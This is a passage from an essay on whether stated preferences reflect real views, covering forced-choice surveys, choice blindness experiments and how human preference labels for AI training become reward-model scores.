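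Nielsen and Rigotti also gave participants a reason to admit when they were unsure. If participants are paid according to the gamble they pick, it is unclear what to pay someone who answers "I don't know". Participants were instead told that a computer would use their answers to learn which gambles they liked, and might then choose between two new gambles for them to determine their payment. The computer would ignore any question they answered with "I don't know", whereas a guess could give it wrong information about their preferences.

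Of the 639 participants, 39% said at least once that they didn't know how they ranked two gambles, but participants gave this answer in only about 3% of all comparisons. They called the gambles equal slightly more often, in about 5%. They seem to have understood the difference between these answers, since nearly everyone who compared a gamble with itself said the two were the same. Participants took longest over the questions they answered with "I don't know", so they probably weren't using that answer to avoid thinking.

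People seem to have said "I don't know" mostly because they were unsure how much risk they wanted to take. Those who were unsure how likely a verb was gave this answer only a little more often than those who felt certain, and stating the exact probability hardly made it less common. Making the gambles more complicated raised the share of people who said "I don't know" at least once from 39% to 76%.

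People gave circular rankings far more often when they had to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti attribute about a third of these cases to ties and failures to rank, which people could not report when they were forced to choose.

They also found that 95% of participants stated a definite preference in one format and the opposite in the other at least once. They interpret these reversals as incomplete preferences that people did not report or did not know they had. The 95% figure is weak evidence for this, since each person had 50 opportunities to reverse. If people made a careless mistake on 6% of the questions, about 95% would reverse at least once (1 − 0.94⁵⁰). Stronger evidence is that people reversed most often on the questions that other people answered with "I don't know", though both would also be more common when people found the options almost equally good.

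Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choice approximates people's tastes fairly well for simple gambles. That seems right for a question that 97% of people can answer. Their conclusion is less reassuring for value judgements, which usually involve more considerations than two sums of money and one probability.

### Whom should a self-driving car save?

A dispute about self-driving cars shows how much an option to decline can matter for value judgements. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results of the Moral Machine, a website where visitors saw accidents in which a self-driving car could not save everyone and decided which group it should spare. The groups differed in up to nine ways, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers used millions of people's choices to estimate how much each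 difference mattered. For example, people tended to spare the young over the old and those of high status over those of low status.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that visitors to the Moral Machine website had no way to say that a car should ignore differences such as sex. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain and asked about one difference at a time. Some respondents had to say which group a car should kill to save the other. The rest could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally. Among respondents who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who were given the equal treatment option chose it.

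The respondents who saved the women presumably answered honestly. If a car must prefer one sex, they may well think it should prefer women. But hardly anyone wanted it to have a preference. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the website had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but it wouldn't follow that people want cars to act on that bias.

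*Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues) defends the researchers' own method. The two outcomes of each accident on the website differed in at least two ways, so a visitor who thought age irrelevant could ignore it and decide based on another difference. If most visitors had done this, the estimated effect of age would have been close to zero. The reply concedes that no individual visitor could say outright that age should not count.

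The original researchers also criticise the wording of Bigman and Gray's options. A car could "kill children and save elderly people", do the reverse, or treat their lives equally. Only the equal option avoids the word "kill", though people would die in that case too. They point out that one could just as accurately describe such a car as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately.

Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In a second study, they worded the equal option to state that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for ignoring sex was still 92.6%, and support for ignoring social status was 84.7%. But on half the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study, and a slight majority now wanted cars to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.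 The wording clearly affected the size of the majorities, but it can't account for most of the support for ignoring sex and status.

Awad and colleagues also let visitors who had made 13 decisions go to a page with a slider for each of the nine differences. Visitors could drag the age slider towards saving the young or the old, or leave it in the middle to treat both equally. Among the 585,531 people who used the page, the most common position was in the middle for sex, fitness, social status, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car should swerve, but not for age, the number of lives, obeying the law, or saving humans over animals.

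However, each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices rather than in the middle, so someone who had been forced to favour the young had to move the slider to undo that preference. Awad and colleagues found much the same pattern among people who had moved a slider, but people often adjust too little from a starting point. The sliders are therefore more convincing evidence where people moved them to the middle, as they did for social status, than where their answers stayed on one side.

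The two teams disagree less than they seem to. The Moral Machine found only a weak preference for saving women over men, and the slider responses support Bigman and Gray's view that most people want the sexes treated equally. The weak preference produced a majority of 87.7% in Bigman and Gray's forced question because the groups differed only in sex. In the Moral Machine's accidents, the number of victims and their ages often mattered more to respondents. A forced question about a single difference can therefore produce a large majority from a weak preference.

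The results do conflict on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while the slider users mostly wanted to save the young. People may also have been answering different questions. Someone can believe that a driver should swerve away from the child in a particular accident and still object to a manufacturer programming every car to value people by age. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods may bring out different parts of preferences that people have not yet settled.

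Equal treatment isn't quite the same as indifference either. Suppose the woman in one of these accidents is slightly younger than the man. Someone who cares about age and is indifferent between the sexes should now save the woman, but someone who objects to ranking people by such features should still refuse to choose. That refusal is itself a value judgement, and a forced choice would record it as a vote for one of the victims.

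### A coin toss for the kidney

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) provide data that help to show what happens to people who would decline to choose when a forced format doesn't let them. They asked two groups of Americans to decide which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, how much they drank and how many children depended on them. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient, while the other group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin". Both groups saw the same 15 pairs, and in each pair the same patient was more popular with both groups.

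The group that had to choose gave 751 votes to the more popular patients and 149 to the others. The group that could flip a coin gave 581 votes to the more popular patients and 74 to the others, and flipped the coin in 275 cases (about 30%).

The more popular patients got 83% of the votes when people had to choose, and 89% of the votes from people who chose a patient when they could have flipped a coin. If the undecided voted like everyone else when they had to choose, these figures should be the same. If they chose at random, each coin flip would count as half a vote for each patient, and the more popular patients would get 77%, which is lower than the actual 83%. McElfresh and colleagues tested both assumptions and rejected them. Their test seems to treat the votes as independent, although each person cast 15, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported significance suggests.

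If the two groups were otherwise alike, we can work out how the undecided voted when forced to choose. Votes for the more popular patient made up 62.5% of all answers in the group offered a coin flip and 83.4% in the forced group. The difference of about 21 percentage points has to come from the 29.6% of answers that would have been coin flips. About 71% of those answers therefore went to the more popular patient, which means the undecided leaned the same way as everyone else, but less strongly.

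This average conceals large differences between questions. The table gives the same calculation for the three pairs on which people flipped the coin most often:

| Pair | Coin allowed: popular patient / other / coin | Forced: popular patient / other | Implied share of the undecided choosing the popular patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth | 22 / 5 / 35 | 54 / 6 | 97% |
| Thirteenth | 29 / 4 / 29 | 55 / 5 | 96% |
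| First | 31 / 5 / 26 | 38 / 22 | 32% |
| All 15 pairs | 581 / 74 / 275 | 751 / 149 | 71% |

With about 60 people in each group, the figures for single pairs are rough, but they suggest that no fixed rule can convert coin flips into the choices people would make if they had to choose. On the tenth pair, more than half of the people who could flip a coin did so, yet nine in ten of those who had to choose picked the same patient. On the first pair, the undecided seem to have leaned the other way, if at all.

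The calculation also assumes that offering the coin affects only the people who use it. *Rejectable Choice Sets* suggests that it might make others think harder about whether they have good reason to prefer one patient. If so, the two groups differ in more than the format, and 71% is only an approximation.

McElfresh and colleagues give an example that may explain results like the one for the tenth pair. Two patients who need a kidney are identical, except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. In their studies, people who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less. When people could flip a coin to decide, most did.

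This comes close to a small-improvement test. Nobody has grounds to prefer one of two identical patients, so having one fewer drink a week ought to decide the choice for anyone who counts it in a patient's favour. The forced answers suggest that most people do, at least slightly. But most would still rather toss a coin, perhaps because they think one drink a week is too small a reason to let someone die.

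The forced answers reveal a weak leaning that the coin flips conceal, which might be useful to a hospital that could not toss a coin. But they also hide that most people would refuse to rank these patients. The forced answers show near-unanimous support for the lighter drinker, so an allocation system trained on them would turn a weak leaning into a rule and choose that patient every time. McElfresh and colleagues point out that this rule would be biased against everyone who drinks more than average.

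### Why people flip the coin

People might flip a coin because the patients seem equally deserving, but McElfresh and colleagues considered other reasons too. They turned five of them into mathematical models. Each model gives a score to choosing the first patient, to choosing the second and to flipping the coin. The higher an answer's score, the more likely the person is to give it:

probability of answer r = e^(S_r) ÷ (e^(S_0) + e^(S_1) + e^(S_2))

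S_1 and S_2 are the scores for choosing each patient, and S_0 is the score for the coin. In the simplest model, the score for choosing a patient is how much better that patient's case is than the other's, and the coin has a fixed score, λ. When λ is 1, a person choosing between equally deserving patients flips the coin 58% of the time. If one patient's case is better by 3 points, she flips it 12% of the time and otherwise nearly always chooses that patient.

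In a second study, 132 people each judged 40 random pairs of patients with the coin available. The researchers set aside the 26 who never used it and looked for the model that best predicted the answers of each of the other 106. In the table, u(i) and u(j) stand for how strong the person considers each patient's case.

| The person tends to flip the coin when | Score for the coin | Best model for |
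|---|---|---|
| The two cases are about equally strong | λ | 29 people |
| Both cases are strong | 2 × the smaller of u(i) and u(j), minus λ | 22 people |
| One case is much stronger than the other | 2 × the difference between u(i) and u(j), minus λ | 11 people |
| Neither case is strong enough | λ | 8 people |
| Neither patient is clearly better on every characteristic | λ | Nobody |

The first and fourth models give the coin the same score but differ in how they score the patients. The fourth scores each patient by the strength of their own case, so the coin is more attractive when both cases are weak, even if one is stronger than the other. For the remaining 36 people, the best predictor was a neural network for 30, a standard model of choice for five and random guessing for one.

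These results are evidence against the assumption that people flip a coin only when the patients seem equal, but they don't show why any particular person flipped one. The researchers fitted each model to only 20 of a person's answers, and the models' predictions were often about equally good. It is also hard to believe that 11 people flipped a coin because one patient was clearly more deserving. That result, which also surprised McElfresh and colleagues, suggests that the models were partly fitting noise.

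Some possible reasons are not in the models. People may not want to "play God", or may think a lottery is the only fair way to decide who lives. Others may want more information. When Keswani and colleagues interviewed people about kidney allocation, 6 of the 20 were unsure of their judgements, and some said that knowing more about the patients might change their decision.

All of these people would give the same answer, to flip a coin. A researcher could separate some of them by strengthening one patient's case, for instance by giving her another dependent child. People who thought the patients equally deserving should now choose her, while people who think only a lottery is fair should still flip the coin. Those who wanted more information might do either, so the researcher would have to ask them what they wanted to know.

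## Check whether people stand by the answer, and whether answering changed them

Asking people to explain their answers is a useful check only if they would notice when an answer wasn't theirs. Suppose the town clerk shows the birdwatcher and the commuter cards with B, the concert hall, ticked, though neither chose it, and asks them why they did. The birdwatcher would presumably say there had been a mistake, but the commuter might not notice and might justify the choice by praising the acoustics.

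In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden ran a similar test with photographs. Participants looked at two women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph they had rejected.

According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected by the end of the experiment. Some participants justified their choice by citing features that only the face in their hand had, while others described the face they had actually chosen. Failing to notice such a swap is called choice blindness.

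### Arguing for the other side

A stranger's face is easy to forget, and little depends on which of two strangers is more attractive, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the trick on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles. The others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be able to monitor email to fight terrorism.

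Some of the statements were on a strip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the strip stuck to the clipboard's back, exposing the same statements with their meaning reversed. Someone who had given a 9 to forbidding surveillance now had a 9 beside a statement in favour of permitting it. The experimenter asked her to read out three of her answers, two of them to reversed statements, and confirmed each one by asking "so you do agree that...?" before she explained it.

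Participants immediately corrected 34% of the reversals on general principles and 49% of those on current issues, and said afterwards that they had noticed a few more. In all, 69% missed at least one of their two reversals. Independent raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original ratings, and judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their first answer at least once.

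Participants with more extreme ratings noticed reversals more often, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of a 1 or a 9. People who said they held strong moral opinions noticed no more often than anyone else. Participants who defended reversed answers gave arguments that fitted at least as well as those they gave for unaltered answers. So someone's ability to defend an answer is weak evidence that she held it beforehand.

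In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues used a similar trick shortly before the 2010 Swedish election. Voters marked their voting intention on a line running from one coalition to the other, and rated 12 policies that divided the two. For 113 of the voters, the experimenter secretly filled in a second form that favoured the opposite coalition and stuck it over the original. These voters explained about four of the altered answers each, and corrected only 22% of them.

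The experimenter then added up the answers with each participant, and 92% accepted a total that put them on the other side, which is unsurprising given that they had already accepted the individual answers. More surprisingly, their voting intentions moved towards the false total by an average of 16 points on the 100-point line, compared with two points in a control group of 47 people who discussed their real answers.

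Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% of participants were willing to consider changing coalition, but this includes people who were undecided from the start. About 29% moved away from a side they had favoured, with 10% switching to the other side and 19% becoming undecided. About half of those whose intentions did not change said they were going by their ideology or their past votes. They seem to have been surer of their side than of their views on particular policies, which fits the earlier finding that people's general outlook is more stable than their answers to individual questions.

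### The same trick with AI responses

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people recruited online do an annotator's job, each comparing 20 pairs of AI responses. The pairs came from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected for training its assistants. For ten of the pairs, after choosing, participants saw a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and had to explain why it was better. In four of those ten cases, it was the response they had rejected.

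One pair of responses explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the response that mentioned Venus shining in the morning sky. The next page showed the other response, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this second response as "specific and accurate".

Participants explicitly objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so they let 91% pass. Wu also compared their explanations with the two responses:

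| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was the wrong response | 18 | 9% |
| Described the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the rejected response on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

The table makes the participants look much less blind than the 91% figure does. Of the 111 explanations that described one of the responses without objecting, 62% described the one the participant had originally chosen. One person praised a response for its detail on what Columbus wanted, which appeared only in the response no longer on the screen. People like this were probably writing from memory without rereading the page. They missed the swap but remembered something they had liked about their choice, which suggests they had a reason for it.

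Some participants also noticed more than they said at the time. Eleven objected at least once, and nine others never objected but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. These 20 people made up 40% of the group.

Fifty people is a small sample, and the stated margin of error (86% to 94% of swaps undetected) is probably too narrow because it treats each person's four swaps as independent. Language models classified the explanations. They should reliably spot a sentence like "This is not the answer I selected", but it is harder to tell which response a vague compliment refers to. Wu checked the classifications by hand, and a later review by more language models changed 13 of them.

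Participants saw the rejected response alone, which may also have made swaps harder to spot than in ordinary annotation, where people can often see both responses throughout. Many of the choices were probably close as well, since participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time.

An ordinary annotation platform stores the annotator's original choice. Whether she would have recognised that choice a moment later matters only as evidence of how she made it, and for that purpose it matters a great deal whether people notice a swap without saying so. Wu argues that this silent noticing makes no difference to AI training, because the platform records only a label. That would be true if someone were swapping the labels, as Wu did in a separate experiment on reward models.

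### Noticing and keeping quiet

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how often people notice a swap without mentioning it. In their first experiment, 41 people chose one colour photograph from each of 30 pairs on a computer, which later showed them the wrong photograph eight times. The researchers tracked participants' pupil size, because pupils widen when people are surprised. Afterwards they told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all 30.

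Participants had objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. From the sheet, they picked out 83% of the swaps they had not objected to, and wrongly picked about 3% of the other pairs. Their pupils had also widened at the swaps they did not report. Ten people had never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Others had assumed they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made an error.

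In a second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of faces, participants objected about as often but remembered much less, later picking out only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had widened even at swaps that they neither reported nor picked out later. The widening might reflect surprise or the effort of making sense of an unexpected face, so the memory test is the better evidence of silent noticing.

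People who had not noticed a swap at the time could still pass the memory test by looking at each pair and working out which photograph they would have chosen. But their preferences must then have been steady enough for them to reconstruct their choices. Either way, failing to report a swap did not mean that they had no preference.

We may not be able to infer from these results how many people stayed silent in the other studies. With eight swaps in 30 rounds, participants had many chances to become suspicious, and only 24% objected to the first swap. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that people may have different reasons for keeping quiet when an experimenter performs a card trick in front of them. Someone handed the wrong photograph may not want to accuse the experimenter of a mistake.

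### What an unnoticed swap shows

A person may miss a swap because her preference was weak. Grassi and colleagues found that participants objected more often when they had been confident in their choice, which supports this explanation. But weak preferences can't explain every miss, since people in the moral survey missed nearly a third of the reversals of their most extreme ratings.

People can also miss swaps because they remember the options poorly, as the difference between the colour photographs and the faces suggests. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85% of swaps. An annotator reads two unfamiliar texts that may differ in only a few sentences. She could have a good reason to prefer one and still fail to recognise it when it appears by itself.

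People also tend to trust a written record of their answers. Nearly everyone who corrected an answer in the Swedish surveys assumed they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person in the election study suspected a trick. Someone willing to doubt her own memory may accept an answer she never gave, then try to work out why she would have given it.

Hall and colleagues consider using the swap in their moral survey as an "acid test", counting an opinion as real only if its holder notices when someone reverses it. They hesitate because this would mean that half of Swedes had no articulate views on the most prominent moral issues of the day. Converse might have found that plausible, since he thought that over 80% of Americans had no real view on the private-business question.

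A better reason to reject the test is that people can pass it by remembering their answer, without holding a view. The commuter, who always ticks the first box, might notice immediately if someone showed him a card with the second box ticked, and so pass the test without caring about either project.

### Does choosing change what people like?

The swaps in the election study shifted people's voting intentions, which suggests that people's views can change when they believe they have given an answer. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s that making a real choice has the same effect. In 1956 Jack Brehm had people rate several items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and rate them again. They tended to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions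 conflict. Someone who has turned down a good item can ease that discomfort by deciding the item wasn't so good.

Brehm's result can also appear when nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose 100 residents each give both of the town's projects a rough rating of 6 out of 10. Half actually value the wetland at 7 and the concert hall at 5, and the other half feel the opposite. When they have to choose, each picks the project she prefers. If they then rate the projects again, with new errors that cancel out on average, the chosen projects will average 7 and the rejected ones 5. The gap has grown from zero to two points, although everyone likes both projects as much as before.

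In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen explained this problem and found it in a study of four-year-olds. The children chose between two stickers they seemed to like equally, then between the rejected sticker and a third one. They took the rejected sticker 37% of the time. The original researchers expected 50% if the children's preferences hadn't changed, so they concluded that rejecting the sticker had made the children like it less.

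But suppose each child had slight preferences among stickers A, B and C from the beginning. There are six possible orders, and a child who chooses A over B must have one of three: ABC, ACB or CAB. Only the first puts B above C, so we should expect children to choose B over C about a third of the time even if their preferences never change. They actually chose B 37% of the time, which is close to that.

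Chen and Risen then measured the effect directly. They had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the other half chose afterwards. Among students who chose before re-ranking, the two prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places in favour of the chosen one. In the other group, the prints moved apart by 1.75 places before the students had chosen between them, so most of the apparent effect of choosing could not have come from the choice.

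In a second study, 100 students knew that they would receive the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places when students chose first and by 0.94 when they chose last, a difference just short of statistical significance. Alós-Ferrer and Shi argue in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, though part of it can be saved. The experiments do not depend on the proof, because the rankings in them moved before students chose.

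Researchers can avoid the problem by using a group that chooses last, as Chen and Risen did, or by getting everyone to make the same choice. They can also have people choose without seeing the options, so that the choice reveals nothing about their tastes. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that controlled for the problem, with a total of 2,191 participants. It found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, and no sign that the effect came from journals publishing only successful studies.

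Choosing therefore seems to change preferences somewhat, though perhaps not in every kind of decision. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large online experiment on risky decisions that found no support for the effect. The studies with ratings also began with items that people had already evaluated, so they show that choosing can strengthen or weaken an existing liking, but not that ticking a card can give the commuter a view he did not have.

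### Choosing again after a swap

Secretly swapping a choice is another way around the problem Chen and Risen identified, because the experimenter picks at random which choices to swap. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) used the card trick on 40 people. Each participant explained six choices between faces, three of which the experimenter had swapped. Participants then chose from all the pairs again, with no swaps.

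When there had been no swap, participants chose the same face again 93% of the time. After a swap, they returned to their original choice only 57% of the time. They did so 44% of the time when they had not noticed the swap and 82.5% when they had, though people who notice may have stronger preferences to begin with. When participants rated each face separately at the end, they rated their original choices 1.2 points higher than the rejected faces if there had been no swap, but only 0.2 points higher after one.

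Some people may have picked the swapped face again because they remembered "choosing" it and wanted to be consistent. That is less likely to explain the final ratings, since participants saw the faces one at a time and had no earlier choice to repeat. The change may still be due in large part to participants having explained their choice. They had held the photograph and thought of reasons to like it, which is more than someone does when ticking a card and posting it.

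The preferences were not entirely new, either. Even among people who had missed the swap and argued for the other face, more than four in ten went back to their first choice. It is also unclear how long such changes last. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback in a related experiment made people see themselves as more open to the opposing candidate, but claims only that the effect was at least momentary. The town could check for lasting effects by sending its card to a random half of residents and asking everyone about the projects months later.

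### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

An answer can also influence the answers that follow it. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described an experiment with American business students and six products, including two wines and a computer keyboard. Each student said whether she would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then stated the most she would pay for it. Students with above-median numbers offered 57% to 107% more, depending on the product, than students with below-median numbers.

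The students' prices were still sensible in relation to each other. Nearly all the students offered more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. In another experiment, people first considered an offer of either 10 or 50 cents to listen to an unpleasant noise, then said how much they would want for listening to it. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for more, but both groups wanted more for longer noises. The researchers called this pattern coherent arbitrariness.

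Attempts to repeat these findings have had mixed results. Oscar Bergman and colleagues found a similar effect with Swedish students in 2010, but in 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found little or no effect on what people would pay for ordinary goods and lotteries. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Arbitrary numbers may therefore influence prices less than the first experiments suggested.

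When they do influence answers, a person's answers can be consistent with one another without reflecting values she held beforehand. A researcher who saw only one student's prices would find nothing wrong with them. The effect of the arbitrary starting number shows only when the researcher compares students who began with different numbers. Similarly, the effect of judging the seriousness of deaths against different standard losses showed only in a comparison of the two groups.

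In all these experiments, the starting point affected how much people said something was worth but had little effect on how they ranked the options. That is reassuring for pairwise comparisons, which measure only the ranking. But a first choice could still influence later ones if people try to be consistent. The commuter who has ticked the wetland might decide that he is someone who favours nature, and answer the next nineteen cards accordingly.

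The town could test for this by starting half of its residents with a card on which nearly everyone picks nature, and the other half with one on which nearly everyone picks culture. All of them would then answer the same nineteen cards. If the residents who started with nature chose it more often on those cards than the other half did, the first answer would have influenced the later ones, even if each person's answers looked consistent.

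## How a preference label becomes a reward

The town counts its cards once and throws them away, but an AI developer uses preference labels to train a reward model that will score responses no annotator has seen. An answer from an annotator who has no preference can therefore affect far more than the pair being compared. The harm depends on which answers the developer accepts and on how people choose when they have no view.

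### What annotators can answer

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought human comparisons to the field, allowed more kinds of answer than most of its successors. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, of simulated robots or video games. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they were unable to compare them, so both the teacher and the violinist would have had a suitable answer. The researchers stored a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out the pairs that people could not compare.

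Developers of language models mostly removed these boxes. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic showed crowdworkers two responses and asked them to choose which one to proceed with. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) let annotators mark either response as "better" or "slightly better", but did not let them mark a tie. Some pairs differed only in punctuation, and the researchers told annotators to call one of those responses slightly better. About 18% of labels were "slightly better", and training gave them the same weight as "better", so a difference in punctuation could count as much as a factual error.

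Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* (2023) could mark a response as "negligibly better" or say they were "unsure", but the data still consisted of more than a million two-way comparisons. The share of these labels rose sharply over 14 weekly batches, as Meta sampled responses from better and better models and annotators found it hard to choose between two good responses. If other developers see the same pattern, more forced choices will have no real preference behind them as models improve.

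In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) left out a tie option to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make annotators look harder for differences. Annotators chose among six grades, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, or said that neither response was valid. Survey researchers dropped the "no opinion" option because of the same worry about satisficing.

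Three to five annotators judged most pairs, after scoring each response separately for helpfulness. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still had an overall winner, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that comparisons reveal finer differences. But they calculated the winner from the three most similar labels, a method that often produces a winner even when annotators choose at random. If annotators with no preference each call a random response slightly better, all three in a group of three will agree 25% of the time. At least three will agree 62.5% of the time in a group of four, and always in a group of five.

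The firm that hires the annotators may also affect their answers. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same scale for more than 40,000 pairs. One company's annotators tended to choose "better", while a second company's, who handled the non-English pairs, more often chose "slightly better". The researchers suspect the first company trained people to give stronger judgements, though the non-English questions may also have been easier and produced more similar responses.

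### Ties that developers throw away

Other researchers let annotators report ties and then discard them. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses a public dataset called MultiPref and ignores the roughly 26% of annotations that are ties, in both training and evaluation. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) removed every tie before releasing 6,858 votes by real users on pairs of websites built by AI models. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot responses written with and without access to their personal information, and called them "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgements. The researchers built their reward model from only the 291 pairs where someone found one response "much better", because people were less likely to repeat a slight preference.

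For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta required annotators to grade the winning response on a four-level scale with no tie, then trained only on pairs in the top two grades.

People can choose ties often when they have the option. In a check of answer quality for *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators marked 39 of 96 pairs as equally good. Still, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that few human preference datasets allow indifference, since a tie seems to give a developer no useful information about either response.

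In either case, someone who downloads a finished dataset may see only winners and losers. A forced-choice format leaves the hesitant answers in the data, where they look like all the others. If the developers instead removed ties afterwards, the hesitant answers are gone, and the data exaggerate how often people had a preference, much as the forced question about the estate tax did.

A format can also turn one answer that reflects no preference into several labels. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), annotators in five countries chose their preferred response from a set of four. Researchers who need pairs can count each choice as three wins, one over each rejected response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) turned 3,144 choices into 9,432 comparisons this way. If an annotator picked at random, the data would contain three labels that agree with one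 another.

Annotators who do hold a value may have no way to express it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that responses which models write independently tend to reflect the same secular and individualist values. An annotator with traditional values who sees two such responses is like the worker who feared unemployment but could only choose "fighting rising prices". When the researchers had a model write four deliberately different responses, training could pick up preferences for traditional values that it had previously missed. An AI judge labelled the responses in that experiment, so it shows what a model can learn from labels but not how human annotators would choose.

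### From a label to a score

The Bradley-Terry model connects labels to scores. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the probability that an annotator chooses A is:

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) ÷ (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The chance of choosing A depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's is 1 point higher, and 88% when A's is 2 points higher. Adding 100 points to both scores doesn't change this chance. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that the scores therefore show which response people prefer, but not whether either is any good.

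Training makes the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower. If annotators label many similar pairs and choose the same kind of response a fraction p of the time, the score gap that minimizes the average loss is log(p ÷ (1 − p)). A 73–27 split therefore leads to a gap of about 1.

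The formula therefore allows for inconsistent answers, but it treats all inconsistency as a sign of a small difference in quality. A 73–27 split would also occur if 46% of annotators firmly preferred A and the other 54% tossed a coin. As with the two imaginary towns, the split alone can't show which is the case.

Developers often have only one person's answer to each comparison. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* lists one annotator per prompt for Anthropic's dataset and for another well-known one, PRISM. The record is the same whether the annotator firmly preferred A or clicked on it because it came first. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) used only datasets with at least two annotators per response, to estimate how much people disagree. Even then, a 3–2 split might reflect a real disagreement or five people choosing at random.

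Christiano and colleagues made some allowance for answers that reflect no preference. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, however much better one clip is than the other, so the predicted chance of choosing the better clip never rises above 95%. This keeps an occasional slip on an easy pair from counting as strong evidence. But the assumed rate of random answers is the same for every question, and the method cannot identify which answers were random.

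Developers can also use the strength of a preference. Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", which has much the same effect as counting each "much better" label three times. This raised accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7% on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons for testing reward models. Requiring a larger score gap for a stronger preference did not help. Giving weaker preferences less weight limits the damage from labels given by annotators without a view, provided that those annotators choose "slightly better".

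### If people without a view toss a coin

Suppose 30% of the labels come from annotators who have no preference and choose at random, and the rest come from annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If the true reward gap between two responses is 2, 88% of the annotators with a preference choose the better response, as do 50% of those without one. Overall, the better response is chosen 77% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of about 1.2.

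| True gap | Choose the better response, among those with a view | Choose it, among everyone | Gap the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 66% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 88% | 77% | 1.19 |
| 4 | 98% | 84% | 1.64 |

The better response still gets the higher score, but the scores no longer separate "better" from "much better" well. At most 85% of the labels can favour the better response, however large the true gap is, so the learned gap cannot exceed 1.73.

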